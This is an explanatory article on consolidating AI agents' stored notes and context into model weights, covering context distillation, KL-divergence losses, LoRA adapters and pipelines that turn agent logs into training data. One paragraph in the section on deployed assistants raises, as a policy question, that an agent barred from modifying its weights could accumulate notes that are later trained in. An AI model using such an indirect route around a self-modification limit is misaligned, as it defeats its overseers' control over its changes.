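# Consolidating agent memories and contexts into model weights

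## Agent memory, context and weights

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands, open files and call other programs. Many agents return to the same project for weeks or months, and most of them keep what they learned as text in notes, logs and instructions, which the software stores and shows to the model again later. In consolidation, a developer or an automatic process trains the content of that text into the model, so that its effect remains after the text is gone.

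A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Its weights are the numbers, billions of them in a current model, that determine its predictions. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual continuation of a text and adjusts each weight slightly to make that continuation more likely. Training normally stops when a company releases the model, and every request after that uses the same weights.

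The context is the text the model receives when it answers, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any file the agent has just opened. Its length is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. A model can pick up a rule from its context and follow it immediately, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

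External memory is whatever an agent stores outside the weights for later use. It affects the model only when it is loaded back into the context. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, starts every session with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software then loads a file of instructions written by people (CLAUDE.md) and an index of notes the agent writes for itself (MEMORY.md). It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. Longer notes sit in separate files, which the agent opens when it needs them. Other systems search the stored entries for the few closest to the current task and paste those into the context.

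Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and can change all its weights. A method that needs fewer computing resources trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and keeps the original weights fixed. A common type of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid, which has 16 million weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 has only 128,000 numbers to train.

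### One lesson in three places

Suppose a coding agent has to upload an 80 MB archive to its company's file server, and the server returns an error. After a few attempts, the agent works out that the server rejects files over 50 MB. It splits the archive into two 40 MB parts, which upload successfully, and adds a line to its notes saying to split files over 50 MB before sending them to this server.

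The lesson stays in the context for the rest of that session, along with the record of the failed uploads. By the next morning only the note is left, and it helps only if it gets back into the context. If the company then fine-tuned the model on examples of the lesson, and the training worked, the agent would split large files even without the note in its context.

| Where the lesson is | Cost per use | Persistence | Reach |
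|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Tokens on every request in the session | Until the session ends or a summary drops it | This session |
| Saved note | Tokens whenever the note loads, sometimes a search as well | Until someone edits or deletes it | Any session, on any model, that loads the note |
| Weights | No tokens, but a training run beforehand | Until later training overwrites it or someone restores the old weights | Every session on those weights, and no other model |

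A saved note costs less than the table might suggest. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* explains that business customers pay full price for the instruction file on the first request in a session, then a much lower rate for cached text on requests that follow within about five minutes. One line about a file limit costs almost nothing, but thousands of lines cost more and take up room in the context. Anthropic recommends staying under roughly 200 lines.

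Storing memories in weights costs money up front. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that preparing the training data and training an adapter on a rented processor costs about $5 per user per night. The model had 7 billion weights, which is small compared with the models behind commercial assistants.

A lesson stored in the weights can apply more widely than a note, which can help or hurt. Suppose someone asks the agent to back up the customer database, without mentioning uploads or file sizes. A search of the notes may miss the line about the 50 MB limit, and the agent repeats its old mistake, while a model with the lesson in its weights may split the backup unprompted. But that model may also split files for another server that has no limit. It may also keep splitting files after the company raises this server's limit to 500 MB, a change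 that would take one edit in the notes.

### The case for moving memory into weights

The most practical argument is that context runs out. Months of work produce more text than any window holds, and coding assistants commonly handle the overflow by compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. Dennis and colleagues measured the effect of repeated compaction. They generated ten software-development conversations of roughly 50,000 to 65,000 tokens, compacted each to about a sixth of its length, added a new conversation of similar size, and went through this cycle three times. Then they asked 1,146 questions about the original conversations. The model answered 90.1% correctly with the full original in its context and 36.8% after three rounds of compaction, with most of the loss in the first round. A model with the facts trained into an adapter and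 no context answered 80.4% correctly.

That is a large gap, but the test setup favored the weights. They were compared only with summaries, and the compacted model had no notes file to consult. In Claude Code, the main CLAUDE.md file survives compaction because the software reloads it from disk, so a 50 MB rule in that file would have lasted through all three rounds. The training examples also had the same question-and-answer format as the test.

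A bigger store of notes eases the shortage of space but makes search matter more. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare such a store to a diary, which helps its owner only if the owner consults it and the current situation is similar enough to bring the entry to mind. A search that returns ten entries will also fail on a task that needs eleven, unless the model can work out the missing one. Xu and colleagues accept that better search or a longer context fixes this particular problem.

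Xu and colleagues mainly argue that an agent that learns only by storing text remains what they call a "frozen novice". Its weights after any number of sessions equal its weights at the start (θₜ = θ₀). Its notes may improve its results a great deal, but each session begins with the same model and a larger pile of notes. The word "novice" comes from research on human expertise. In 1981 the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues showed that beginners in physics sort problems by surface features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts sort them by principles, such as the conservation of energy. Xu and colleagues take this to be a change in how people represent knowledge, rather than in how much they have stored, and argue that adding examples to a file produces no such change in a model.

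For one kind of task they have a proof. Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts and the agent must combine them in pairs, which gives *N* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 combinations, and suppose the agent has stored the answers to *n* of them. It gets those right. On the others, the unchanged model has to reason from whatever examples the search returns, and is right at most a fraction *a* of the time. Overall accuracy therefore cannot exceed

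*n*/*N* + (1 − *n*/*N*) × *a*.

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If *a* is 0.6 and the target is 90%, the agent needs to store at least 3,713 answers, or three-quarters of the total. A model that trains on examples can learn from far fewer if a simple rule governs the combinations, because the number it needs then depends on the rule's complexity. If that complexity grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, storage needs on the order of *k* times as many examples as training.

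The argument depends heavily on *a*. A strong model may infer the rule from a handful of retrieved examples, and once its accuracy on new pairs reaches the target, the theorem no longer separates the two approaches. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they have no experiment on a frontier model that gives both approaches the same computing budget. The evidence they cite from other researchers is mixed. One comparison found that agents did better with their reflections in weights, especially on unfamiliar types of question, while others favour retrieval for plain facts. The 50 MB lesson hardly needs the theorem, since a model that reads the note can apply it. The lesson supports a more modest point, that without the note the agent will make the same mistake it made on its first day.

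### The case for learning in text

Letta, a company that builds software for agents with long-term memory, defines an agent as weights plus context. Two copies of one model with different instructions and histories can behave like entirely different agents. Letta therefore argues that changing the context changes the agent, and that most learning can happen that way. It grants that a growing log is a poor form of learning and that models reason worse when the context gets very long. To address this, it proposes having the agent rework its notes between sessions, removing contradictions and drawing general patterns from particular episodes.

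The advantages it lists are mostly about control. Anyone can read the line about the 50 MB limit, check it against the server and delete it. The same line will work with a later model, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. If a change to the notes makes things worse, the developer can restore the previous version. With training, developers must also decide whose experience to include, since separate models for each user are hard to maintain and a shared model may leak private data between users. Developers also select training data and test the results carefully, and they could not repeat that work every time an agent runs into a file limit.

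Xu and colleagues reply that an agent that reworks its notes is still a novice, only a better organised one. The two positions differ less on practical design. Xu and colleagues want raw, temporary and user-specific information to stay in searchable text, and they call retrieval the right choice for products so far. Letta expects agents eventually to distil their text memories into weights, mainly for efficiency, using the text to generate the training data.

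Recent experiments suggest that whether a lesson works better in weights or in context depends on the kind of lesson. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, divided the experience of agents that operate phone apps into four kinds and tested each both as retrieved notes and as training data for an adapter. On a simulated phone, the positions of buttons and fields worked better in weights, by 4.9 percentage points of task success. Multi-step procedures worked better in context, by 4.2 points, as did preconditions for an action's success, by 4.1. Corrections of failed actions did better in weights by 1.5 points, but this difference was often indistinguishable from zero. Broadly, the weights suited knowledge that recurs across unrelated tasks, and the context suited knowledge that applies only in a particular state. By these definitions, the 50 MB lesson falls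 into both groups, because the size limit is a precondition and splitting the file after a failed upload is a correction.

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, got a more lopsided result with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a cube. Tu trained models on the actions and reasoning of a teacher that could look up its own past attempts. These models succeeded 1 percentage point more often than models trained on the actions alone, a difference well within chance. Letting one of the trained models search the teacher's memories, with its weights unchanged, added 34 points. Tu tentatively suggests that training shifted the average movement, while retrieval supplied the correction for each case. This was one training recipe on a simple task, and the test was too small to rule out a useful effect from training. On a harder task, the advantage of retrieval shrank to 6 points, which could also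 be chance.

### What deployed assistants do

Commercial assistants mostly keep each user's memory in text, and the main product changes of 2026 have improved that text. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving facts during conversations in April 2024, usually when the user asked it to. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that compiles memories from past chats to use as context in later ones. The version released in June 2026 also updates memories as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

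Anthropic uses the same word for a similar feature, introduced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). It reviews an agent's past sessions on a schedule and updates the agent's memory, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process writes a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged, so a developer can discard the result. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar process in its coding agent, Codex, which turns earlier threads into local files.

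Some products do update their models' weights based on use. Letta gave the example of the model that completes code in the editor Cursor, and Cursor has since extended the method to its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts the weights, checks for regressions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The cycle improves one model shared by all users and is not meant to teach it about a particular company's server. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has that setting switched on.

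A few companies want to go much further. The startup Engram plans to put a team's knowledge directly into model weights, an approach its founders describe in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Quartz (2026) reported that Engram had raised $98 million by its launch in June. Its work with Microsoft 365 is still a pilot, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

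The distinction between text and weights also matters for proposals to forbid AI systems from modifying themselves. Suppose a ban covers changes to weights but exempts external memory. An agent could spend months recording its experience in notes, and a training run could then move those notes into its weights. It is unclear whether the exemption would allow the agent to change its weights indirectly in this way.

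## Context distillation: training a model to act as if it still saw a text

Context distillation trains a model to respond without a text roughly as it would with that text in its context. It is the basic method for consolidating a note into the weights.

Fine-tuning the model on the note itself would be easier, but it would make the model more likely to produce the note, which is different from acting on it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context gives 64 a very high probability of coming next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not expect a new text to open with 64, though it picks up the pattern once the text starts counting. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the line "split files over 50 MB before sending them to this server"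 would get better at writing that line, but might still try to upload an 80 MB archive whole.

### The procedure

To put the 50 MB rule in the coding agent's weights, its developers need the note, requests where it matters, and two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, receives the note, and the other, the student, does not. In older forms of distillation, the teacher and student have different weights, and the student learns from that difference. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) point out in *Learning by Distilling Context* that here the two start with the same weights, so the training signal comes entirely from the difference in their inputs.

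Training repeats the first four of these steps many times:

1. The training program picks a request, such as "send the 80 MB archive to the file server". It gives the teacher the note and the request, and gives the student the request alone.
2. One of the two models writes a response.
3. Both models process that response token by token. At each position, each model produces a probability for every token that could come next.
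4. The program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and adjusts the student's weights slightly to bring them closer. In the basic version the teacher's weights do not change.
5. At the end, the developers discard the teacher and stop loading the note.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q* over the same tokens *v*, it is

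KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) × ln(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)),

where Σ means adding up over all the tokens. In words, divide *P*'s probability for each token by *Q*'s, take the natural logarithm, and average the results, weighting each token by its probability under *P*. The total is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. The order matters because the first set supplies the weights. Researchers speak of forward KL when the teacher comes first and reverse KL when the student does.

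Suppose the agent is about to name its next action in its response, and only "split" and "upload" are possible. The teacher, which sees the note, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward KL term | Reverse KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| split | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.35 | 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) = −0.30 |
| upload | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = −0.21 | 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.66 |
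| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.15 nats | 1.36 nats |

"Split" contributes most to the forward sum because the teacher gives it a high probability and the student a low one. "Upload" contributes most to the reverse sum because its probabilities are the other way round. With only two options, both sums lead to the same correction, since raising the student's probability for one option lowers it for the other.

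The two directions have very different effects when the student gives the right action a very low probability. Suppose it gives "split" only 0.001. Forward KL rises to about 5.9 nats, while reverse KL rises only to about 2.3. A model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities. Forward KL pushes on the score for "split" with a strength of 0.90, but reverse KL pushes with a strength of only 0.009, because it weights each token by the student's probability. With the original numbers, the two pushes were 0.70 and 0.57.

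*E²-OPSD* (2026) describes how forward and reverse KL differ in general. Forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability for a token the teacher uses approaches zero, so minimizing it favours a student that covers all the teacher's options. Reverse KL grows without limit when the student keeps some probability on a token the teacher rules out, so minimizing it favours a student that concentrates on a few options the teacher rates highly.

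### Two losses

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. Let *Pₜ* be the teacher's probabilities at position *t* of a response, given the note, the request and the response so far. Let *Qₜ* be the student's probabilities at the same position, without the note. For a response of *n* tokens, the two standard losses are:

- **Off-policy:** the average of (1/*n*) Σₜ KL(*Pₜ* ‖ *Qₜ*) over responses the teacher wrote.
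- **On-policy:** the average of (1/*n*) Σₜ KL(*Qₜ* ‖ *Pₜ*) over responses the student wrote.

Each loss depends on which model writes the response and which direction of KL divergence the loss uses. Researchers pair these two choices in different ways. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) defines on-policy and off-policy only by which model writes the response.

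Training on the student's own responses lets it practise recovering from mistakes. A teacher with the note splits the archive straight away, so a student trained on the teacher's responses never practises recovering once it has started to upload the whole file. In on-policy training, the student makes that mistake itself, and the teacher's next-token probabilities then favour stopping and splitting the archive. For the same reason, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al., 2023) trained students on their own outputs in ordinary distillation. It found that the best measure of the gap between teacher and student depended on the task.

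Forward and reverse KL are both minimized when the student matches the teacher exactly, but the student gets there only if it has enough capacity and training reaches the optimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that language models rarely meet those conditions in practice. *ErrOPD* (2026) compared the two directions early in training. After 42 steps on student-written sequences, reverse KL had changed the gap between student and teacher at one decision by less than 1%, while forward KL had closed 72 to 80% of it. However, forward KL slightly widened the gap on the other tokens, and with a second model, Olmo 3, it cut the share of valid outputs to about 90%.

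### Why probabilities teach more than answers

A developer could instead collect the teacher's answers and fine-tune the student on those, without using the teacher's probabilities. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that minimising forward KL is equivalent to ordinary training on samples from the teacher, so on average both methods push the student in the same direction. The samples are much noisier, though. One answer from the teacher will probably be "split", and copying it pushes the student towards giving that word a probability of 1. It takes around a hundred answers to estimate the true 0.9 to within about 0.03, while a single set of the teacher's probabilities gives the exact value, along with the probability of every other token in the vocabulary.

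Training a model on another model's probabilities, rather than only the correct labels, can make it much more accurate. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a speech-recognition model on 3% of the usual data. Its accuracy on new recordings was 44.5% when it learned from only the correct labels and 57.0% when it learned from another model's probabilities, close to the 58.9% of a model trained on all the data.

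Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined these probabilities in a language model. Their teacher had to repeat a reference answer given in its context. At the positions where it was least certain, it gave the reference token an average probability of 0.55 and spread the rest over sensible alternatives, such as "mass" for "weight". Ordinary fine-tuning raised the reference token's probability to 0.94 at those positions and nearly eliminated the alternatives, while distillation raised it only to 0.86. Spreading some of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary did not give the same benefit, so the choice of alternatives seems to matter.

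Storing a probability for each of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens at every position takes a lot of memory, so Snell and colleagues approximated the teacher's probabilities with 100 sampled tokens per position. Later work often stores probabilities for only the few hundred most likely tokens.

### The first experiments

Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced context distillation to free space in the context window. Their prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. It improved the model's behaviour but filled much of a context window of 8,192 tokens. Using forward KL on a large body of text, they trained models of up to 52 billion weights to make the same predictions without the prompt as they had made with it. The distilled models cut toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People who compared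 the two in conversation preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss. Askell and colleagues suggested repeating the process, and compared that to giving the model "a long-term memory or pseudo-identity".

Snell and colleagues developed the technique into a general way of learning. On ten language tasks, a model scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them, measured by overlap with reference answers. After distillation it scored 34.7 without instructions, keeping about three-quarters of the gain. Distillation also taught a model to do without written steps. A small model added eight-digit numbers with 93% accuracy using a written scratchpad. A student model trained only on its final answers improved from 0% to 95% without writing any steps.

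Their most direct comparison with fine-tuning used a task in which the model turns English questions into database queries. With eight worked examples in its context, the model answered 28.2% correctly. After distillation, it answered 27.9% correctly without the examples in context, compared with 18.9% after fine-tuning on the same examples. The distilled model also trained on extra questions that the teacher had generated and answered, so learning from the teacher's full probabilities may explain only part of its advantage over fine-tuning.

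One of their experiments bears on the worry that a distilled rule might spread too far. They trained a model to link four index numbers to four tasks, then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. When each number appeared only with its own task's usual kind of input, the model scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, because it had learned to go by the input and largely ignore the number. When they mixed the inputs, it scored 70% with the right number and only 16% with a wrong one. Similarly, if every training request for the 50 MB rule mentioned the same server, nothing in training would teach the student to tie the rule to that server.

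### Distilling a model's own lessons

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a context more like an agent's notes. The model worked through 30 problems and wrote general lessons after each one, without access to the correct answers. One lesson was that fixing a position simplifies problems about circular arrangements. The combined list of lessons became the context, and 50 steps of on-policy training with reverse KL distilled it into the weights.

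They used maths problems and two small text games with some of the rules withheld. In Frozen Lake the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban pushes a box to a target. They also distilled ready-made instructions for answering medical questions and for recognising offensive text. The off-policy baseline trained on the teacher's responses with forward KL. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or games won, using the list of lessons that scored best in a preliminary test.

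| Task and model | No context | Text in context | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Offensive text, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The lessons clearly reached the weights, but the evidence for on-policy training is weaker. The games used 128 test rounds, so the advantage over the baseline is three rounds in Sokoban and four in Frozen Lake. The baseline also differed in both the source of the responses and the direction of the KL divergence, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

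Surprisingly, the students beat the models that still had the text. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the students saw in training, but those problems came without answers, and the students learned from them only through the teacher. Part of the explanation may be that, for the maths and games, Ye and colleagues saved the student every two steps and reported the version with the highest test score, which inflates any trained model's score relative to an untrained one's.

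In the same work, adding raw records of past attempts to the context lowered maths accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%, while adding the extracted lessons raised it to 77.4%. Lessons written by an 8-billion-weight model could hurt smaller models that read them directly, but the smaller models improved when the larger model served as their teacher and they trained on its probabilities. The Sokoban score was 53.9% when the teacher's weights stayed fixed and 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student at every step.

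### Learning from worked answers

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked answer to each question as context and told it to answer in its own way after reading the example. On a task of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the training problems alone and all of them with the matching example. The student then wrote its own answers and trained on the teacher's probabilities.

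The test of new facts used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. For this test, the teacher received both the article and the answer.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
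| On-policy distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid in 2025, depended on the new facts without mentioning them. The distilled model answered them nearly as well as a model that had the article in its context. The poor result from training on the articles alone fits the counting example, since that model had learned to continue the articles more than to answer questions from them.

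The same method taught one model three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost each skill as it learned the next. On the tool task, training on the student's own responses also worked better than two ways of training on the same teacher's responses. This is better evidence for on-policy training than the Sokoban result, because the teacher was the same. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice.

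The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long, because the student had to keep writing new answers. It also needs a model that makes good use of its context. On science questions, a student with 3 billion weights did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 7 billion did 4 points better and one with 14 billion did 7 points better.

Zhu and colleagues got a much worse result from the same method. They trained three models on questions about recent news, on which the models initially scored 1.5% or less. On-policy distillation raised the scores to between 6% and 10%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised them to between 36% and 48%. They argue that a student that doesn't know the facts writes wrong answers, and that the teacher's probabilities along a wrong answer are a poor training signal. Their own method, which uses forward KL on the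 reference answer, reached 38% to 46%.

The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Zhu and colleagues gave the teacher the answer but not the article, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that a teacher with only the answer taught new facts less well than one with both. Two of Zhu's three models were also smaller than Shenfeld's. Still, on-policy training seems best suited to refining what a model can already partly do. That probably includes following the 50 MB rule, because a coding model can already split a file and only has to learn when to do it.

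### When the text comes back

Both standard losses compare the teacher with a student that lacks the context. Neither directly constrains what the student does if the context appears in its prompt again, which could easily happen if a developer trains a note into the weights and forgets to delete it from the agent's files.

In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied Ye and colleagues' method in 14 settings, then gave the trained models the original text again. In eight settings, the text made the model perform worse. After training, for example, Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.8% of medical questions correctly without its instructions and 65.3% with them. It had scored 73.2% with the same instructions before training, so training damaged its ability to use them.

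Wang and colleagues added a second loss term that penalises the student when restoring the text changes its probabilities. In 12 of the 14 settings, this reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong when the text was restored. In a version of Frozen Lake where the text was still helping, it cut the win rate with the text from 86.5% to 70.1%. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

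### The student learns only what the context changed

Because the two copies start out identical, the KL divergence is zero at any position where the note leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged, and the student learns nothing there. Snell and colleagues tested the effect of adding written explanations to the teacher's instructions. As expected, the student gained more from distillation on tasks where the explanations helped the teacher more, with a correlation of 0.75 across the tasks.

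Distillation therefore teaches the student how a note changes the teacher's responses, and may leave out much of what the note says. Suppose the note also records that a colleague named Priya set the 50 MB limit. If no training request brings that up, the teacher's responses will be much the same with or without it, and the student will probably not learn who Priya is. If a note is so badly written that it doesn't change the teacher's responses, the student learns nothing from it.

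The student also picks up unwanted effects of the context. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' student models began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because their teachers had one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this. More generally, *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) warns that a context that makes the teacher differ more from the student does not necessarily make it a better teacher.

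Another difficulty arises when the right response depends on information the student will never have. For example, there could be two servers, one with the limit and one without, and requests that read only "send this to the server". The teacher's notes identify the server, so the teacher gives "split" a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The student sees the same request in both cases, so minimizing KL in either direction leads it to give 0.5 every time. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites research that attributes failures in mathematics to this kind of averaging, where the teacher has a solution to each problem and the student must later work without one.

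A better score after distillation does not prove that the context was responsible. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) re-examined two related methods whose teachers are given correct answers or feedback. The gains did not carry over consistently to new problems, and came largely from overfitting or from reasoning habits the model already had. A specific rule like the 50 MB limit is easier to check. The developers can ask the trained agent, without the note, to send files of 40, 60 and 80 MB to this server and to another one. The training requests need the same variety, because the student learns the rule only from requests where the note changes what the teacher does.

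## Turning stored experience into training data

A developer can write the training requests for one rule about file sizes by hand, but an agent that works every day collects hundreds of lessons. Most consolidation methods therefore have a language model read the agent's records and write the training data.

### Why raw logs make poor training data

Fine-tuning on the raw logs tends to work badly, although it would be simpler. For example, the log of the 80 MB upload contains several failed attempts to send the whole file. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every action in the training text more likely, including the failed ones, so the model could learn to try sending the whole file before splitting it.

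Most of a log also contains nothing worth learning. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes raw histories as dominated by redundant program output, repeated dialogue and irrelevant detail. The file limit might take up two lines in a log of several thousand.

A model learns little from even a clean text if it sees the text in only one form. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on single passages, then asking it questions about each passage without showing the passage. Accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Dennis and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li that offers a likely explanation. In that study, models that had seen a fact in one wording memorised it but often failed to answer simple questions phrased another way, while models that had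 seen many paraphrases answered reliably.

### From a log to training items

Most methods go through similar stages. The agent's software records a trajectory, the full sequence of requests, actions and results in a session. A model reads the trajectory, reflects on it by writing down what went wrong and what fixed it, and condenses this into short lessons. This model may be the agent itself or a second, often stronger model. A model then turns each lesson into rehearsal data, usually short requests with good responses. A filter discards some of these items, and a script fine-tunes the agent's model on the rest, normally with settings that a person chose in advance.

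For the 50 MB note, the rehearsal data might look like this:

| Request | Response to learn | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Send the 80 MB archive to the file server | Split it into two 40 MB parts and upload both | The original case |
| Back up the customer database to the file server | Check the size of the backup, find that it is 120 MB, and upload it in three parts | A request that mentions neither size nor splitting |
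| Why did last night's 70 MB upload to the file server fail? | The server rejects files over 50 MB, so resend it in two parts | Explaining the rule |
| Send the 30 MB report to the file server | Upload it whole | A file under the limit |
| Send the 80 MB archive to the design team's server | Upload it whole | A server without the limit |

The items about the 30 MB report and the design team's server are meant to keep the model from applying the rule too broadly. The report item is easy to write because the note gives the limit. But neither the note nor the log shows whether the design team's server also has a limit. A model that writes the server item from the note alone is guessing, and a wrong guess would be trained into the weights along with the rule.

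### A pipeline run by a second model

The adapter that answered 80.4% of questions in Dennis and colleagues' test came from a pipeline with three stages, which they call reflection, synthesis and training. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, did the first two.

In the reflection stage, Claude read each conversation three times and listed the facts worth keeping. A script merged the three lists and removed entries with the same name. For each remaining fact, Claude wrote 20 short exchanges that the user might have in future, varying the type of question and the length and tone of the answer. If the fact was a lesson from a mistake, the assistant in the exchange did the right thing without making the mistake first. Because the three readings often produced overlapping facts, each underlying idea ended up in roughly 40 to 60 exchanges.

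The pipeline produced about 920 facts and 18,000 exchanges for each original conversation and its three continuations. The researchers trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with eight passes over this data. Training took about 1.5 hours on a data-centre processor or 8.2 hours on a consumer graphics card.

The results varied with the kind of memory. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

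| Kind of memory | Questions | No training or context | Three rounds of compaction | Trained adapter, no context | Full original in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing preferences | 184 | 31.8 | 62.0 | 94.3 | 91.1 |
| Lessons from mistakes | 154 | 9.1 | 36.3 | 74.6 | 93.0 |
| Project facts | 808 | 7.7 | 31.5 | 78.2 | 89.3 |

The trained model fell furthest behind the model with the full text in context on lessons from mistakes, such as the 50 MB rule. Preferences were retained best, perhaps because they are general and come up repeatedly. The trained model scored slightly higher on them than the model with the full text, although that difference could be chance.

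It was hard to tell when to stop training. The share of wrong answers fell until the eighth pass through the data, but the average loss on held-out text, which developers usually watch, was lowest after the third pass and had about doubled by the twelfth. Such a rise normally means that a model is overfitting. Here it came from a small number of tokens to which the model gave almost no probability, often where a different wording would have been just as correct. The median loss per token tracked the share of wrong answers almost perfectly. Dennis and colleagues chose eight passes by using the test questions themselves, which probably inflates the final score a little.

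A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the original conversations, extracted the facts, wrote the training exchanges and test questions, and graded another model's answers. If Claude misread a conversation, it could easily repeat the error in both the training data and the answer key, and the test would count the wrong answer as correct.

### Rewriting a conversation from several angles

*Parameters as Agentic Memory*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, relies more on rewriting. Its method, Reflective Memory Optimization (REMO), cuts a long conversation into overlapping windows. The overlap presumably keeps related turns, such as a failed upload and its eventual fix, together in at least one window.

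REMO then rewrites each window from four views: intrinsic, cross-turn, network-structuring and interaction-oriented. Judging by their names, these restate what a passage contains, connect turns that are far apart, link facts to one another, and phrase the result as an exchange with a user. REMO then trains a LoRA adapter on the rewritten text with ordinary fine-tuning. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for very long conversations, it did better than both retrieval-only systems and other learned memories. The gains were largest on questions about the order and timing of events. Rewriting across turns plausibly helps with these questions because a list of separate facts easily loses that information.

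*ParamMem*, also from ICML 2026, reports that agents reflecting on their own work tend to repeat themselves, and that more varied reflections correlate with more success on tasks. To add variety, it trains a separate module on reflections from many tasks and uses it to generate new ones. A pipeline that asks one model for 20 versions of a lesson may also get repetitive results.

### Training on an agent's own successful runs

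Some pipelines train on whole trajectories instead of written lessons. This is a common way to internalise a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads into its context for a certain kind of task. The agent first attempts many tasks with the skill loaded. The pipeline then keeps the runs that succeeded according to the task environment, removes the skill from their context, and fine-tunes the same model on them.

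Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, found a flaw in this recipe. Successful runs often include remarks such as "according to the task guidance, I need to create this file". Once the skill is removed, training on these runs rewards the model for citing guidance it can't see. They studied household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), a simulated online shop (WebShop) and grid puzzles in which the agent must infer a rule from a few examples (ARC-AGI-1). Depending on the task and model, 18% to 75% of successful runs contained such a reference. On the household tasks, telling the agent not to mention the skill raised the share from 38.9% to 51.9%, and some runs cited that instruction too.

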